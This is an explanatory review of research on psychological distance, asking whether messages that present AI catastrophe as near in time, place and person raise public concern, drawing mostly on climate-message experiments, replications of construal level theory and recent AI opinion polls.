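# Whether framing AI catastrophe as near in time, place and person raises concern

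## What does it mean for a catastrophe to feel near or far?

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself and from the here and now. For about two decades, researchers have used the idea to explain why people who accept that climate change is real do so little about it. Campaigners concluded from that work that people will care and do more if the danger feels close. Some people who warn of AI catastrophe now reason in much the same way. AI catastrophe here means harm from advanced AI on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

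Suppose a campaigner drafts one warning twice. The distant draft reads:

> Later this century, AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, with grave consequences for civilisation.

The near draft reads:

> Within three years, AI could be doing your job and running the pumps that bring water to your town. Some of the people building it fear they will lose control of it soon after, and if they did, your family would be harmed too.

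The near draft is a proximizing message, meaning one intended to make the risk feel closer. The campaigner who wrote it hopes that readers who feel the risk is close will worry about it, support laws against it and perhaps act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a campaigners' case of this kind, arguing that talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation.

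The drafts differ partly in the facts they claim. "Within three years" is a forecast, so a reader who believes it learns something new. Mentioning the reader's town and family adds almost no information, since a worldwide loss of control would reach every town and family anyway. If those words change anyone's mind, they do it by changing how the risk feels.

### The four dimensions

The standard definition comes from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) defines distance as how far something is from the self in the here and now, in time, space, social distance and "hypotheticality", which is roughly how unlikely or unreal it seems. Their theory adds that people think of distant things abstractly and near things concretely. In *Climate Change From a Distance*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) put the same four dimensions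 more simply as when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all.

| Dimension | AI: near, then far | Climate: near, then far |
|---|---|---|
| Time (when?) | Loss of control within three years; loss of control late in the century | A heatwave this summer; sea levels in 2100 |
| Space (where?) | An AI system running the local waterworks; a laboratory in another country | A hurricane in one's own state; a cyclone on another continent |
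| Social closeness (to whom?) | One's own job or children; workers in general | People like oneself; people in poorer countries |
| Likelihood (whether?) | A danger one thinks probable; a science-fiction plot | Wildfire smoke one can smell; a projection one doubts |

A risk can feel near on one dimension of distance and remote on another. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) reports interviews with 1,822 people across Britain in early 2010, with separate questions for each dimension. Climate change seemed fairly near in time and place, with 41% thinking Britain was already feeling the effects and 53% expecting their own area to suffer some. But 46% thought it would mostly affect developing countries, and 70% agreed that its effects were uncertain. The belief about developing countries had no significant correlation with how soon people expected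 effects or how sure they were that climate change was real. A message that makes a risk feel nearer on one dimension may therefore leave the others unchanged.

AI also seems nearer in some respects than in others. Many Americans already think it is near in time. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that the US public's median guesses in 2023 were two years to artificial general intelligence and five to superintelligence, excluding people who answered "never". Swedes seem to have expected a longer wait. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), many respondents put both human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence more than 20 years away.

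How likely a catastrophe seems is a separate question from how near it feels. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%. A reader can accept these alarming numbers and still conclude that extinction probably won't happen. The public may hold a similar view. About two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, according to a poll in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But in a poll for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% of registered voters agreed that extinction was *likely*.

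The best evidence on social closeness concerns jobs rather than catastrophe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for people, while only 30% of those in work were concerned about their own jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% of adults surveyed in the summer expected AI to harm employment, and 29% of those surveyed in the spring feared for their own job or hours. The gap is narrower than these figures suggest, because 30% of the spring sample did not work. Among those who did, about two in five were worried.

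### From message to action

The campaigner's hope rests on a chain of five steps:

1. **Message.** A person reads or hears a warning that places the risk soon, nearby or in their own life.
2. **Felt nearness.** The risk seems closer to that person than it did before.
3. **Worry.** The person becomes more concerned about it.
4. **Policy support.** The person comes to favour measures against it, such as safety standards for AI companies.
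5. **Behaviour.** The person acts: writes to a legislator, gives money, votes differently.

Researchers need to measure each step after the message separately, because people can change on one and not on the next. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought AI extinction likely but did not place AI among their two most important issues. Policy support can also be more common than worry. In September 2026, the autumn edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. So at least one adult in ten backs the standards without being concerned about survival, and a question about worry alone would have missed their support.

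The British climate survey seems to fit the chain. People for whom climate change felt distant were less prepared to cut their energy use, and when Spence and colleagues took concern into account, the link between distance and preparedness shrank by about three-quarters, as one would expect if distance works mainly through worry. But the distance scale included the opinion that people exaggerate the seriousness of climate change, which is close to being unconcerned. The survey was also taken at a single time, so it can't show whether distance reduces worry or worry reduces distance. Worried people may feel climate change is closer because they look for signs of danger nearby and find them.

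### How a survey experiment tests the chain

To test whether nearness *causes* worry, researchers have to vary nearness and measure how worry changes. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign respondents to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, researchers can attribute later differences to the texts, within a margin for chance. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method to study AI in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, which are summarised by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities.

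In *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, Zhang, Xu and McCauley (2025) analysed answers from 472 adults in Texas. Everyone read a passage about extreme weather and climate change. One group also read about a nearby disaster, Hurricane Imelda, which hit Texas in 2019. Another read about a distant one, Cyclone Idai, which hit Africa in the same year. A control group read no example. If the hurricane readers were more concerned than the cyclone readers, comparing both with the control group would help show whether the hurricane had raised concern or the cyclone had lowered it.

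The researchers then measured felt distance, perceived risk, policy support and willingness to change habits, each on its own scale. The distance questions served as a manipulation check, which tests whether the message changed how near the threat felt, as intended. In a typical item, from the scale in *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts*, people rate how much they agree that "I feel geographically far from the effects of climate change". Wang and colleagues also used a slider from 0 ("right now") to 100 ("in the very distant future").

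In Texas the check failed. Climate change felt no nearer to the hurricane readers than to anyone else, and the texts did not detectably change the other answers either. Because the hurricane paragraph did not make climate change feel nearer, the study is better read as leaving untested whether nearness changes those other answers. Without the distance questions, a researcher might have concluded that nearness does not matter. Zhang and colleagues also found that Texans who already felt closer to climate change saw more risk in it and supported climate policy more. Miller and Rice (2025), in *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, relay the warning that this kind of correlation does not guarantee that a message designed to shrink distance will lead to action.

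When a message does work, the next thing to ask is how much. Researchers usually answer with an effect size: the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose people rate their worry from 0 to 100, the control group averages 50, and the SD is 25 points, so that about two-thirds of people answer between 25 and 75. Then:

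- an effect of 0.1 SD raises the average to 52.5;
- an effect of 0.3 SD raises it to 57.5;
- an effect of 0.5 SD raises it to 62.5.

A standard deviation (SD) of 25 points is realistic, since concern in the British survey had an SD of 0.77 on a four-point scale, or about 26 points out of 100. Effect sizes can also be expressed as the chance that a random person who read the message is more worried than a random person who didn't. That chance is 50% if the message has no effect, about 53% at 0.1 SD, 58% at 0.3 SD and 64% at 0.5 SD. Even at 0.5 SD, the person who read the message would be the less worried of the two about 36% of the time.

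Detecting small effects also requires large samples. With three groups of roughly 157 people each, the Texas experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 SD between any two groups, but would usually have missed one of 0.1 SD. Its null result therefore rules out a big effect of that paragraph, but not a small one.

Effects also tend to shrink along the chain. If a near message shifted felt nearness by 0.3 SD and each later step passed on half of the shift it received, worry would rise by 0.15 SD, policy support by 0.075 SD and behaviour by less than 0.04 SD, or under one point on the 100-point scale. The one-half is an invented figure, but real data show some shrinkage of this kind. In a further experiment with 414 Texans, Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour by letting people work through up to five tedious sets of numbers, each of which earned 20 cents for an environmental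 group. Climate anxiety and personal values together accounted for 46% of the variation in perceived risk, 27% of the variation in policy support and 5% of the variation in the work people did.

### Why climate is the main comparison, and where it is weak

Most of the evidence on near and far messages comes from climate change, because psychologists have long tested them on that topic. By 2020 there were enough studies for a systematic review, *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, while experiments on AI are few and recent. The two problems are also similar. Both are very large and at least partly in the future, and individuals can do little about either alone, so public support for policy matters more than private precautions.

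But people can already measure climate harm, and many have seen it. Miller and Rice cite a finding that 71% of US residents reported extreme weather in their own community in 2022. For the hikers in their study, who were caught up in wildfires, climate change was close on all four dimensions at once. A climate campaigner in Texas can point to Tropical Storm Imelda, but an AI campaigner has no comparable disaster to point to and must rely on a forecast, an imagined scenario, or some smaller harm that has already happened.

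Worry about a smaller, local harm from AI may not lead to worry about catastrophe. Data centers are probably the most local thing about AI, and in March 2026 Americans opposed having one in their own community by 65% to 24%. Quinnipiac University offered the opponents three possible reasons (electricity costs, water use and noise), none related to catastrophe, and most chose the first two. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country did not rise.

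The difference could also help AI campaigners. If most Texans already feel that climate change has reached Texas, another paragraph about a hurricane won't make it feel much closer. Zhang and colleagues consider this as one explanation for their failed check. An AI catastrophe still seems improbable to many people, so a message could make it feel closer by a larger amount, and disappointing results from climate messages might understate what an AI message could do.

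Removing that distance is harder, however. Climate campaigners can cite broad agreement among scientists that people are warming the planet, but AI experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, and nothing like it has happened before. A vivid description of the reader's own town after people lose control of AI does not settle that dispute, and a sceptical reader may take it for fiction.

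Climate change and AI catastrophe may also differ in timing. Climate change causes repeated damage, and each flood or fire gives some people a new reason to feel that the problem is theirs. An AI catastrophe might come suddenly, without earlier harms of a similar kind. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, worried that only a crisis would make the public treat AI as a pressing issue. If the catastrophe is sudden, that crisis could come too late for public concern to help.

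## Does nearness change how people think, as construal level theory says?

Psychologists who study how distant climate change feels have mostly worked within Trope and Liberman's construal level theory, which links nearness to concrete thought. The theory concerns what people think about when a risk is near, and it doesn't predict that they will worry more. Large replications have also found little sign of the link between nearness and concrete thought.

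### From distance to abstraction

Trope and Liberman start from the fact that people directly experience only the here and now. They have to imagine everything else, and the farther away a thing is, the less detail they include. In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) explain why this might be useful. A request to "play a CD" makes sense only where people have CDs, but a request to "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere. Someone planning for a distant time or place therefore does better to think in general terms.

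*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about why people hold weddings, and pictures well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about how to attend, including what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

Researchers usually measure this difference with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices are:

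- "putting a key in the lock", which describes how a person does it;
- "securing the house", which describes why.

In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 things either tomorrow or next year, and to choose a description of each. Each "why" answer added a point, so a higher score meant more abstract thinking. If the theory is right, someone who imagines locking a door next year should be more likely to choose the "why" answer, "securing the house", than someone who imagines locking it tomorrow. The next-year group did choose more "why" answers, by 0.92 SD, which is a very large effect.

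According to the theory, people who think abstractly give more weight to their values and to how desirable an outcome is, while people who think concretely give more weight to practical difficulties and to circumstances, such as what others around them think. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns. When a campaign was less likely to happen, people were more willing to sign up for attractive offers and less willing to sign up for convenient ones.

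### More worry, or different reasons?

Construal level theory does not imply that near events are more worrying than distant ones. Under the theory, a reader who thinks of AI catastrophe as near should think more about particulars, such as whether a proposed law could be enforced, and the answer might raise or lower their support for it. A reader who thinks of the catastrophe as distant should rely more on general convictions, such as that humanity's survival matters more than profit, and might support the law more strongly for that reason.

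Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered*, made this argument about climate messages and tested it in two experiments. They treated fear as a concrete, immediate reaction and scepticism as a set of abstract beliefs. They therefore expected people with a near focus to judge climate change by how afraid they were, and people with a distant focus to judge it by how sceptical they were. The two groups' average support for action could be exactly the same. (Classing fear as concrete is an assumption. Someone who lies awake over human extinction is afraid of something fairly abstract.)

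In the first experiment, 80 psychology students in the UK read about the causes and effects of climate change. The near and distant texts differed in only three places, where the near text mentioned the UK and the distant text mentioned the whole world. Average support for policies to cut emissions was almost identical, at 3.58 out of 5 among those who read the near text and 3.54 among those who read the distant one.

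The two groups seemed to reach those averages in different ways. Among the near readers, a student whose fear was one SD higher rated the risks of climate change about a third of an SD higher, while among the distant readers fear had no clear connection with perceived risk. Scepticism went with much lower perceived risk among the distant readers but had no clear connection with it among the near readers. The predicted pattern was less consistent for policy support and did not appear for personal intentions.

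This evidence is weak. The sample was small, and the near text did not make students think more concretely when the researchers tested this by having them sort 30 effects of climate change into groups. The risk questions also differed. Students who read the near text rated risks close to home, while those who read the distant text rated risks around the world, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the questions.

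In their second experiment, Brügger and colleagues tried to induce fear themselves. They had 330 UK residents read a near or distant text, this time with more than 20 mentions of places, and watch one of two videos about climate change. The frightening video had dramatic music, thunder and dead cattle on dry ground, while the calmer one had neutral music and living sheep on land without grass. The frightening video raised fear by about 0.6 SD. It did not have more influence on perceived risk, policy support or personal intentions among people who read the near text, though it should have if nearness makes people rely on fear.

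The predicted pattern returned only when the researchers replaced the video with people's own reports of how afraid they felt. Self-reported fear was then more strongly linked to perceived risk and to intentions to cut emissions among near readers than among distant readers, though its link to policy support was no stronger. But the researchers had not assigned this fear at random, so people may have felt afraid because they already thought the risk was high or, as Brügger and colleagues suggest, because they were attached to the place where they lived. The difference between near and distant readers also explained only about 1% of the variation between people. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a near focus strengthens the link between fear and judgement, but no evidence that frightening people changes their judgement.

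The averages in the second experiment also show that a change at one step can fail to produce a change at the next. The near text raised people's estimates of the risk to themselves and their area by about a quarter of an SD, but policy support was almost the same among people who read the near text (3.37) and those who read the distant one (3.36). The frightening video raised fear by more than twice that amount but barely changed perceived risk or policy support.

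### Do near and concrete go together?

Even if thinking abstractly changes people's judgement, a near message can work this way only if nearness makes them think more concretely about the risk in question. Wang and colleagues checked this for climate change in a survey of 217 Australians. Scores on the Behavior Identification Form, which measures how abstractly people think, did not correlate with how distant climate change felt to them.

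One possible reason is that locking a door has nothing to do with the climate. Wang and colleagues therefore added environmental actions to the form in a second survey of similar size. Respondents could describe carpooling, for example, as "sharing transportation with others" or as "reducing the number of cars on the road". This time, people who preferred the abstract descriptions felt closer to climate change, with a correlation of about 0.3, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is probably because the abstract descriptions named environmental goals, so people who cared about the environment preferred them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes the second survey poor evidence against the theory, though it doesn't support the theory either.

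They also ran an experiment with 319 students in Perth, most of whom watched a video of rainfall declining across Western Australia. The researchers varied the video's dates so that severe drought began in 2014, 2050 or 2085. They asked some viewers *how* rainfall was changing, to encourage concrete thinking, and others *why*, to encourage abstract thinking. Neither an earlier drought nor the "how" questions increased environmental behaviour, such as donating. Felt distance and abstraction were again unrelated. This is one of the more relevant tests for AI timelines because its dates span seven decades, while most experiments on the theory compare times less than a year apart.

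### Does the basic effect exist?

Until recently, it was reasonable to think that construal level theory was sound but fit climate change poorly, since hundreds of experiments seemed to support its general claim. Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 of them from 106 papers and found that distance had a medium-sized effect (by convention, about 0.5 SD) on both abstraction and the judgements that are supposed to follow from it.

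Most of the experiments were small, however, which makes them especially open to publication bias. In a study the size of Liberman and Trope's, with 32 people in two equal groups, the groups must differ by at least 0.72 SD for the result to be statistically significant. With 70 people, the typical number in this literature, they must differ by nearly 0.5 SD. If journals mainly print significant results, the published average will be around half an SD or higher, even when the true effect is close to zero.

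Maier and colleagues reanalysed Soderberg's data in 2024 with a newer method of correcting for this bias. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. Maier's team also found far more positive results than such small studies should have produced. Schimmack had reached a similar conclusion in *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) after analysing the published work of New York University psychologists, including Trope.

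But corrections of this kind depend on assumptions. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, which appeared on the same website as Schimmack's attack on the theory, argues that the newer method can pull real effects towards zero. Soderberg and colleagues' own correction gave a range of plausible values that went no lower than 0.23 SD. Because the two methods gave quite different answers from the same studies, settling the matter required new data.

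Calderon and colleagues did so with 11,775 people, mostly students, at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions between July 2023 and October 2024. The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before anyone collected data, which leaves little room for publication bias. Each person completed a version of the Behavior Identification Form for one kind of distance. Two of the four experiments repeated well-known originals, and the other two adapted the same design because the team found no suitable original to repeat. In the table, a positive number means that distance made people's answers more abstract, as the theory predicts.

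| Distance | Near version; far version | Original effect (SD) | New effect (SD), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new home just outside one's own city; outside a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social closeness | A similar person doing things; a dissimilar person | No original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
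| Likelihood | Helping a friend who is 95% likely to get a job and move; 5% likely | No original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only the result for time supports the theory, and the effect is tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. A researcher would need about 4,900 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. None of the 100 earlier experiments that Calderon and colleagues checked was large enough.

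A flaw in the questionnaire probably explains why the result for social closeness seems to contradict the theory. The abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than the concrete ones. For example, "securing the house" sounds more responsible than "putting a key in the lock". People who imagined someone like themselves seem to have picked the more flattering descriptions, which tended to be abstract. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect of social closeness fell to 0.006 SD, and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12 SD.

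SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with two and a half times the original number of participants, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to less than about 0.2 SD. It is therefore unlikely that Calderon's team had picked two unusually fragile experiments to repeat.

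The evidence on later judgements is more mixed. An early paper on the theory reported that people condemn distant wrongs more harshly, but another team then found the opposite. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four larger studies meant to resolve the conflict. Distance in time had no systematic effect on moral judgement, but people condemned socially distant wrongs more harshly, in line with the early paper.

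### What defenders of the theory reply

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the Calderon team's replication, argues that the project was badly run. It says that many participants were inattentive and some were not answering in their native language. It also criticises the translations and describes the near and far versions as confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant the answers sounded. It cites recent large experiments that support the theory, and adds a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new study, both of which show an effect of distance in time.

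Some of these complaints are fair, and the one about pleasantness is right for social closeness. But accepting most of them would still not support the original effect sizes. About 17% of participants failed a question about what they had just read. Excluding them left the effect of time at 0.08 SD, although the interval then just included zero. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the results varied by country or language. The form can detect abstract thinking, since scores rose by 1.42 SD in earlier tests that asked people directly to think abstractly.

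The complaint about weak versions is harder to judge. When the researchers asked people how distant "tomorrow" and "next year" felt, the answers differed by about 1 SD, and the gaps were larger for the other three kinds of distance. But these people had not taken part in the experiment, so their ratings don't prove that participants felt the distance while filling in the form. Laboratories where the rated gap was larger did not find larger effects, which counts against the complaint.

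A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises problems of design and measurement, but it mainly argues that psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of passing or failing them. That may be good advice, and a revised theory might identify conditions in which distance matters more. For now, the most defensible reading is that distance in time makes people think slightly more abstractly, by perhaps 0.1 SD, and that there is no good evidence for the other three kinds of distance.

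### What this leaves for near messages

Construal level theory gives campaigners little reason to expect that a near message will raise concern, even if the theory is correct. It predicts that nearness changes which considerations people rely on, and average concern may stay the same. If nearness changes how abstractly people think by only 0.1 SD, any resulting effect on worry or policy support is likely to be smaller still.

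Near messages could still work in other ways, most obviously by making the threat relevant to the reader. Brügger and colleagues note that, under the theory, distant events can engage people as much as near ones if people expect to be affected at some point. Many people may not expect AI catastrophe to affect them. A 75-year-old who hears that AI could escape human control late in the century may reasonably conclude that she won't live to see it. A forecast of three years removes that reason for ignoring the warning by changing what she believes, even if she doesn't think any more concretely. Participants gave higher estimates of personal and local risk after reading Brügger's near text, which fits this explanation.

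Nearness might also raise concern through emotion, since a threat to one's own family may be more frightening. In Brügger's second experiment, however, people who read the near text reported no more fear than people who read the distant one. That experiment used a single text about climate change in the UK, and a more vivid message or a different threat might frighten people more. Finding out whether near messages raise worry therefore requires experiments that measure worry directly.

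## What do the reviews and the largest trials of climate messages show?

Climate researchers have run dozens of experiments with messages that present climate change as near, and several teams have tried to combine the results. The evidence suggests that these messages shift people's beliefs by roughly 0.1 standard deviations and their policy views by less. The effect on behaviour is unclear.

Reaching that estimate takes some care, because writers on psychological distance often mix surveys that correlate felt distance with action and experiments that try to change felt distance. Reviewers then either count how many studies found an effect or pool the results into an average.

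### Why a correlation does not show that a message will work

Like Spence and colleagues' survey in Britain, other surveys have often found that people who see climate change as closer are more willing to act. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) covers 84 studies. Researchers measured psychological distance or asked people about it in 33 of them, and tried to change it in the other 51. Several of the surveys linked closeness to greater concern and more willingness to cut emissions or prepare for damage.

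But Keller and colleagues report that people who feel close to climate change are also less sceptical about it, hold stronger environmental values and are more likely to think of themselves as green. These are lasting differences, which reading a paragraph about a local flood won't produce. Part of the correlation also comes from how the questions are worded, as in the British survey, because someone who doubts that climate change is happening counts as distant by definition.

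Even the correlation weakens when action would burden people personally. In a survey of Germans and Americans that Keller's team describe, people who saw climate change as a problem today were more supportive of climate policy in general, but no more supportive of measures that would burden them, such as policies against eating meat and driving petrol cars.

*The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, an earlier review, draws on both correlational studies and experiments, which are easy to conflate. It found 253 articles and kept 19. It concluded that people are generally more inclined to act when climate change seems near and concrete, though it noted several studies that found otherwise. The 19 articles include interviews with Germans, surveys of farmers in California and New Zealand, and randomised experiments. One linked New Zealanders' belief in climate change to how close they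 live to the coast. Even if living near the coast does convince people, a message about the sea may not convince someone inland.

### What reviewers found when they counted experiments

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) is the most direct challenge to messages that present climate change as near. It argues that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, that people who see it as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that making it seem closer does not reliably increase action.

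Ben Newell, a psychologist who was not one of the reviewers, gives more detail in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*. The first claim rests on 27 opinion polls from places including China, the US, the UK, Australia and the EU. In 1997, almost half of American respondents already thought climate change had begun. For the third claim, the reviewers examined 30 studies and found very little evidence that changing felt distance leads to more climate action. For example, people who watched videos about local harm had much the same intentions as those who watched videos about harm elsewhere.

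If most people already feel close to climate change, campaigners have been trying to fix a problem that only a minority of their audience has, though that minority is large. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which about 40% of Americans report little or no impact of climate change in their own communities and don't expect much in the next 30 years. Feelings of distance also vary by country. Keller and colleagues found that people in vulnerable places, such as Ghana and Peru, tended to feel very close to the effects, while people in several European studies felt further away.

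The count of experiments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because small studies usually miss small effects. The median experiment in Keller's review had about 330 participants. If near messages increased climate action by 0.1 SD, an experiment of that size with two equal groups would have only about a 15% chance of producing a statistically significant increase. A reviewer counting the results of 30 such experiments would probably find about 25 failures, even though the messages worked.

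If the true effect were 0.3 SD, about 23 of the 30 experiments should succeed. If most fail instead, that is good evidence against an effect of that size, but it doesn't show whether the effect is 0.1 SD or zero.

Keller and colleagues found that researchers were testing different things, which is another problem with counting studies. The "distant" future was ten years away in one experiment, 30 years in another and the end of the century in a third. A "near" place could be the reader's own community, region or country. Some questionnaires asked whether climate change is *mostly* affecting the local area, which leaves no good answer for someone who thinks it affects everywhere.

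Averaging the four dimensions of distance can also hide how they differ. When British schoolchildren aged 10 to 12 wrote questions for climate experts, they tended to place today's effects far away and future effects closer to home. A single distance score would put these children somewhere in the middle.

Many of the messages also did not fully work as researchers intended. The most common kind of experiment in Keller's review compared descriptions of near and distant effects. Researchers checked whether the message changed how distant the effects felt in 23 of these experiments, and the manipulation fully succeeded in 13 and partly succeeded in seven. Some experiments did find stronger intentions to act among people who received the near version, but only three of those also showed that the message had changed felt distance.

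### What happens when researchers pool the results

A meta-analysis compensates for the small size of individual studies by combining their results into one average, with more weight on the more precise ones. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) did this for 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a climate message with people who received none. Many experiments tested several messages or asked several questions, so together they yielded 396 effect sizes.

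Some of those messages were meant to make people doubt climate change, and others presented both sides. Without these, 69 experiments remained, with an average effect of 0.08 SD (95% interval 0.05 to 0.10). That is two points on a 100-point scale where answers have an SD of 25 points. Rode and colleagues also estimated how much the effect varies between experiments, and expected almost all true effects to fall between −0.04 and 0.19 SD. So no group of these messages seems to have had large effects.

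The average also differed by what researchers asked about:

| What researchers measured | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | 0.11 |
| Concern or worry | 0.08 |
| Support for climate policy | 0.01 |

The estimated effect on policy support, from 34 experiments, was a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale, significantly lower than the effects on the other attitudes. Rode and colleagues suggest this is because policies remind people of costs, and because many of the messages aimed to change belief and never mentioned a policy. They left out studies of behaviour.

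Most of these messages had nothing to do with distance. Only six of the experiments tested a message that presented climate change as near, and their average effect was 0.13 SD. Five tested a message that presented it as far away, with an average effect of 0.04 SD. Rode and colleagues list nearness among the most promising approaches, along with emotional and religious messages, but warn that their statistical test is not valid for groups of studies this small and that readers should ignore the estimates. Campaigners can therefore use the meta-analysis to judge what to expect from climate messages in general, but it provides very little evidence about near ones.

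Rode and colleagues found that messages meant to spread doubt had a much larger effect than ordinary messages, averaging −0.29 SD. They also found little sign of publication bias, which makes the low average for ordinary messages easier to trust.

### A trial in 63 countries

The best evidence in favour of near messages comes from a large experiment. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In this design, called a tournament, every exercise is compared on the same outcomes with the same control group, which here read a passage from *Great Expectations*. With nearly 5,000 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as about 0.06 SD.

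The exercise designed to reduce psychological distance had four parts:

1. Participants read that humans are the main driver of climate change and that it already affects every region of the world.
2. They read about recent disasters in their own region. Americans read about the 2021 heatwave in North America and about Hurricanes Harvey and Irma.
3. They chose from a list the parts of their lives that climate change affects, such as health, food production and the economy, and then learned that the correct answer was all of them.
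4. They wrote a few sentences about how these effects would touch them, their friends and family, and their community, imagining that it was happening today.

Afterwards everyone rated four statements about climate change, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", from 0 to 100. The distance exercise raised the average rating by 2.3 points (94% interval 1.6 to 2.9), more than any of the other ten. If answers had an SD of 20 to 25 points, the increase is about 0.1 SD, close to the effect Rode and colleagues found on beliefs.

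The exercise did less well on the other three outcomes.

| Outcome | Best result among the 11 exercises | Result of the distance exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | +2.3 points, from reducing distance | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy | +2.6 points, from writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult | A smaller increase, with little effect on sceptics |
| Willingness to share a climate fact on social media | +12.1%, from alarming facts about climate change | A smaller increase |
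| Trees planted by doing a tedious task | No exercise beat the control group | Apparently fewer trees |

Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, so many people's belief could not rise much. The distance exercise raised belief most among people who were unsure about climate change, and it also raised belief among those who started below 35.

It is hard to say how much of the 2.3 points came from nearness. The exercise began by telling people that humans are the main driver of climate change, and one of the four statements they later rated was "Human activities are causing climate change", so someone who remembered what they had read would score higher. Vlasceanu and colleagues did not include felt distance or worry among their four outcomes, so the trial also can't show whether belief rose because climate change felt closer.

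### Why people planted fewer trees

For the last outcome, participants could work through up to eight pages of numbers, and each page they completed funded one real tree. The task was much like the one Zhang and colleagues gave to Texans. People who had done the distance exercise seemed to fund fewer trees than people who had read Dickens.

One explanation is that participants had run out of patience. The four exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who have just spent several minutes writing about floods may not want to spend several more sorting numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five exercises increased tree planting, but the distance exercise did not. They also raise the possibility that vivid descriptions of harm make planting a tree seem pointless.

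The task was also better at detecting a decrease than an increase, because just over half of the control group planted all eight trees, and no exercise could have made people like them plant more.

The tree results also show why a correlation between two outcomes doesn't mean that raising one will raise the other. In every group, people who supported climate policy more strongly planted more trees. But writing a letter to a child, which raised policy support more than any other exercise, appeared to reduce tree planting. In a linked study, neither behavioural scientists nor the general public could accurately predict the effects on tree planting among the trial's American participants.

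### Does a near message make people work harder?

A later study of some of the same participants had more hopeful results. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 3,055 people in Bulgaria, Greece, Nigeria, Sweden, the UK and the US. Participants first did one of the 11 exercises or read the Dickens passage. They then did the tree task, followed by a second task that involved clicking on boxes.

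The researchers first measured how many boxes each person could click in ten seconds. Then they offered 24 choices between resting and working:

- **Resting** for ten seconds earned three credits for a charity.
- **Working** earned 4, 12 or 20 credits, but only if the person clicked between 50% and 95% of their personal maximum in ten seconds.

In half of the choices, the credits went to a charity that prevents climate change by cutting emissions, and in the other half to one that prevents starvation by providing food. Working and resting took equally long, so people short of time had no reason to prefer resting. Comparing the two charities shows whether an exercise makes people more willing to help the climate in particular or just more willing to click.

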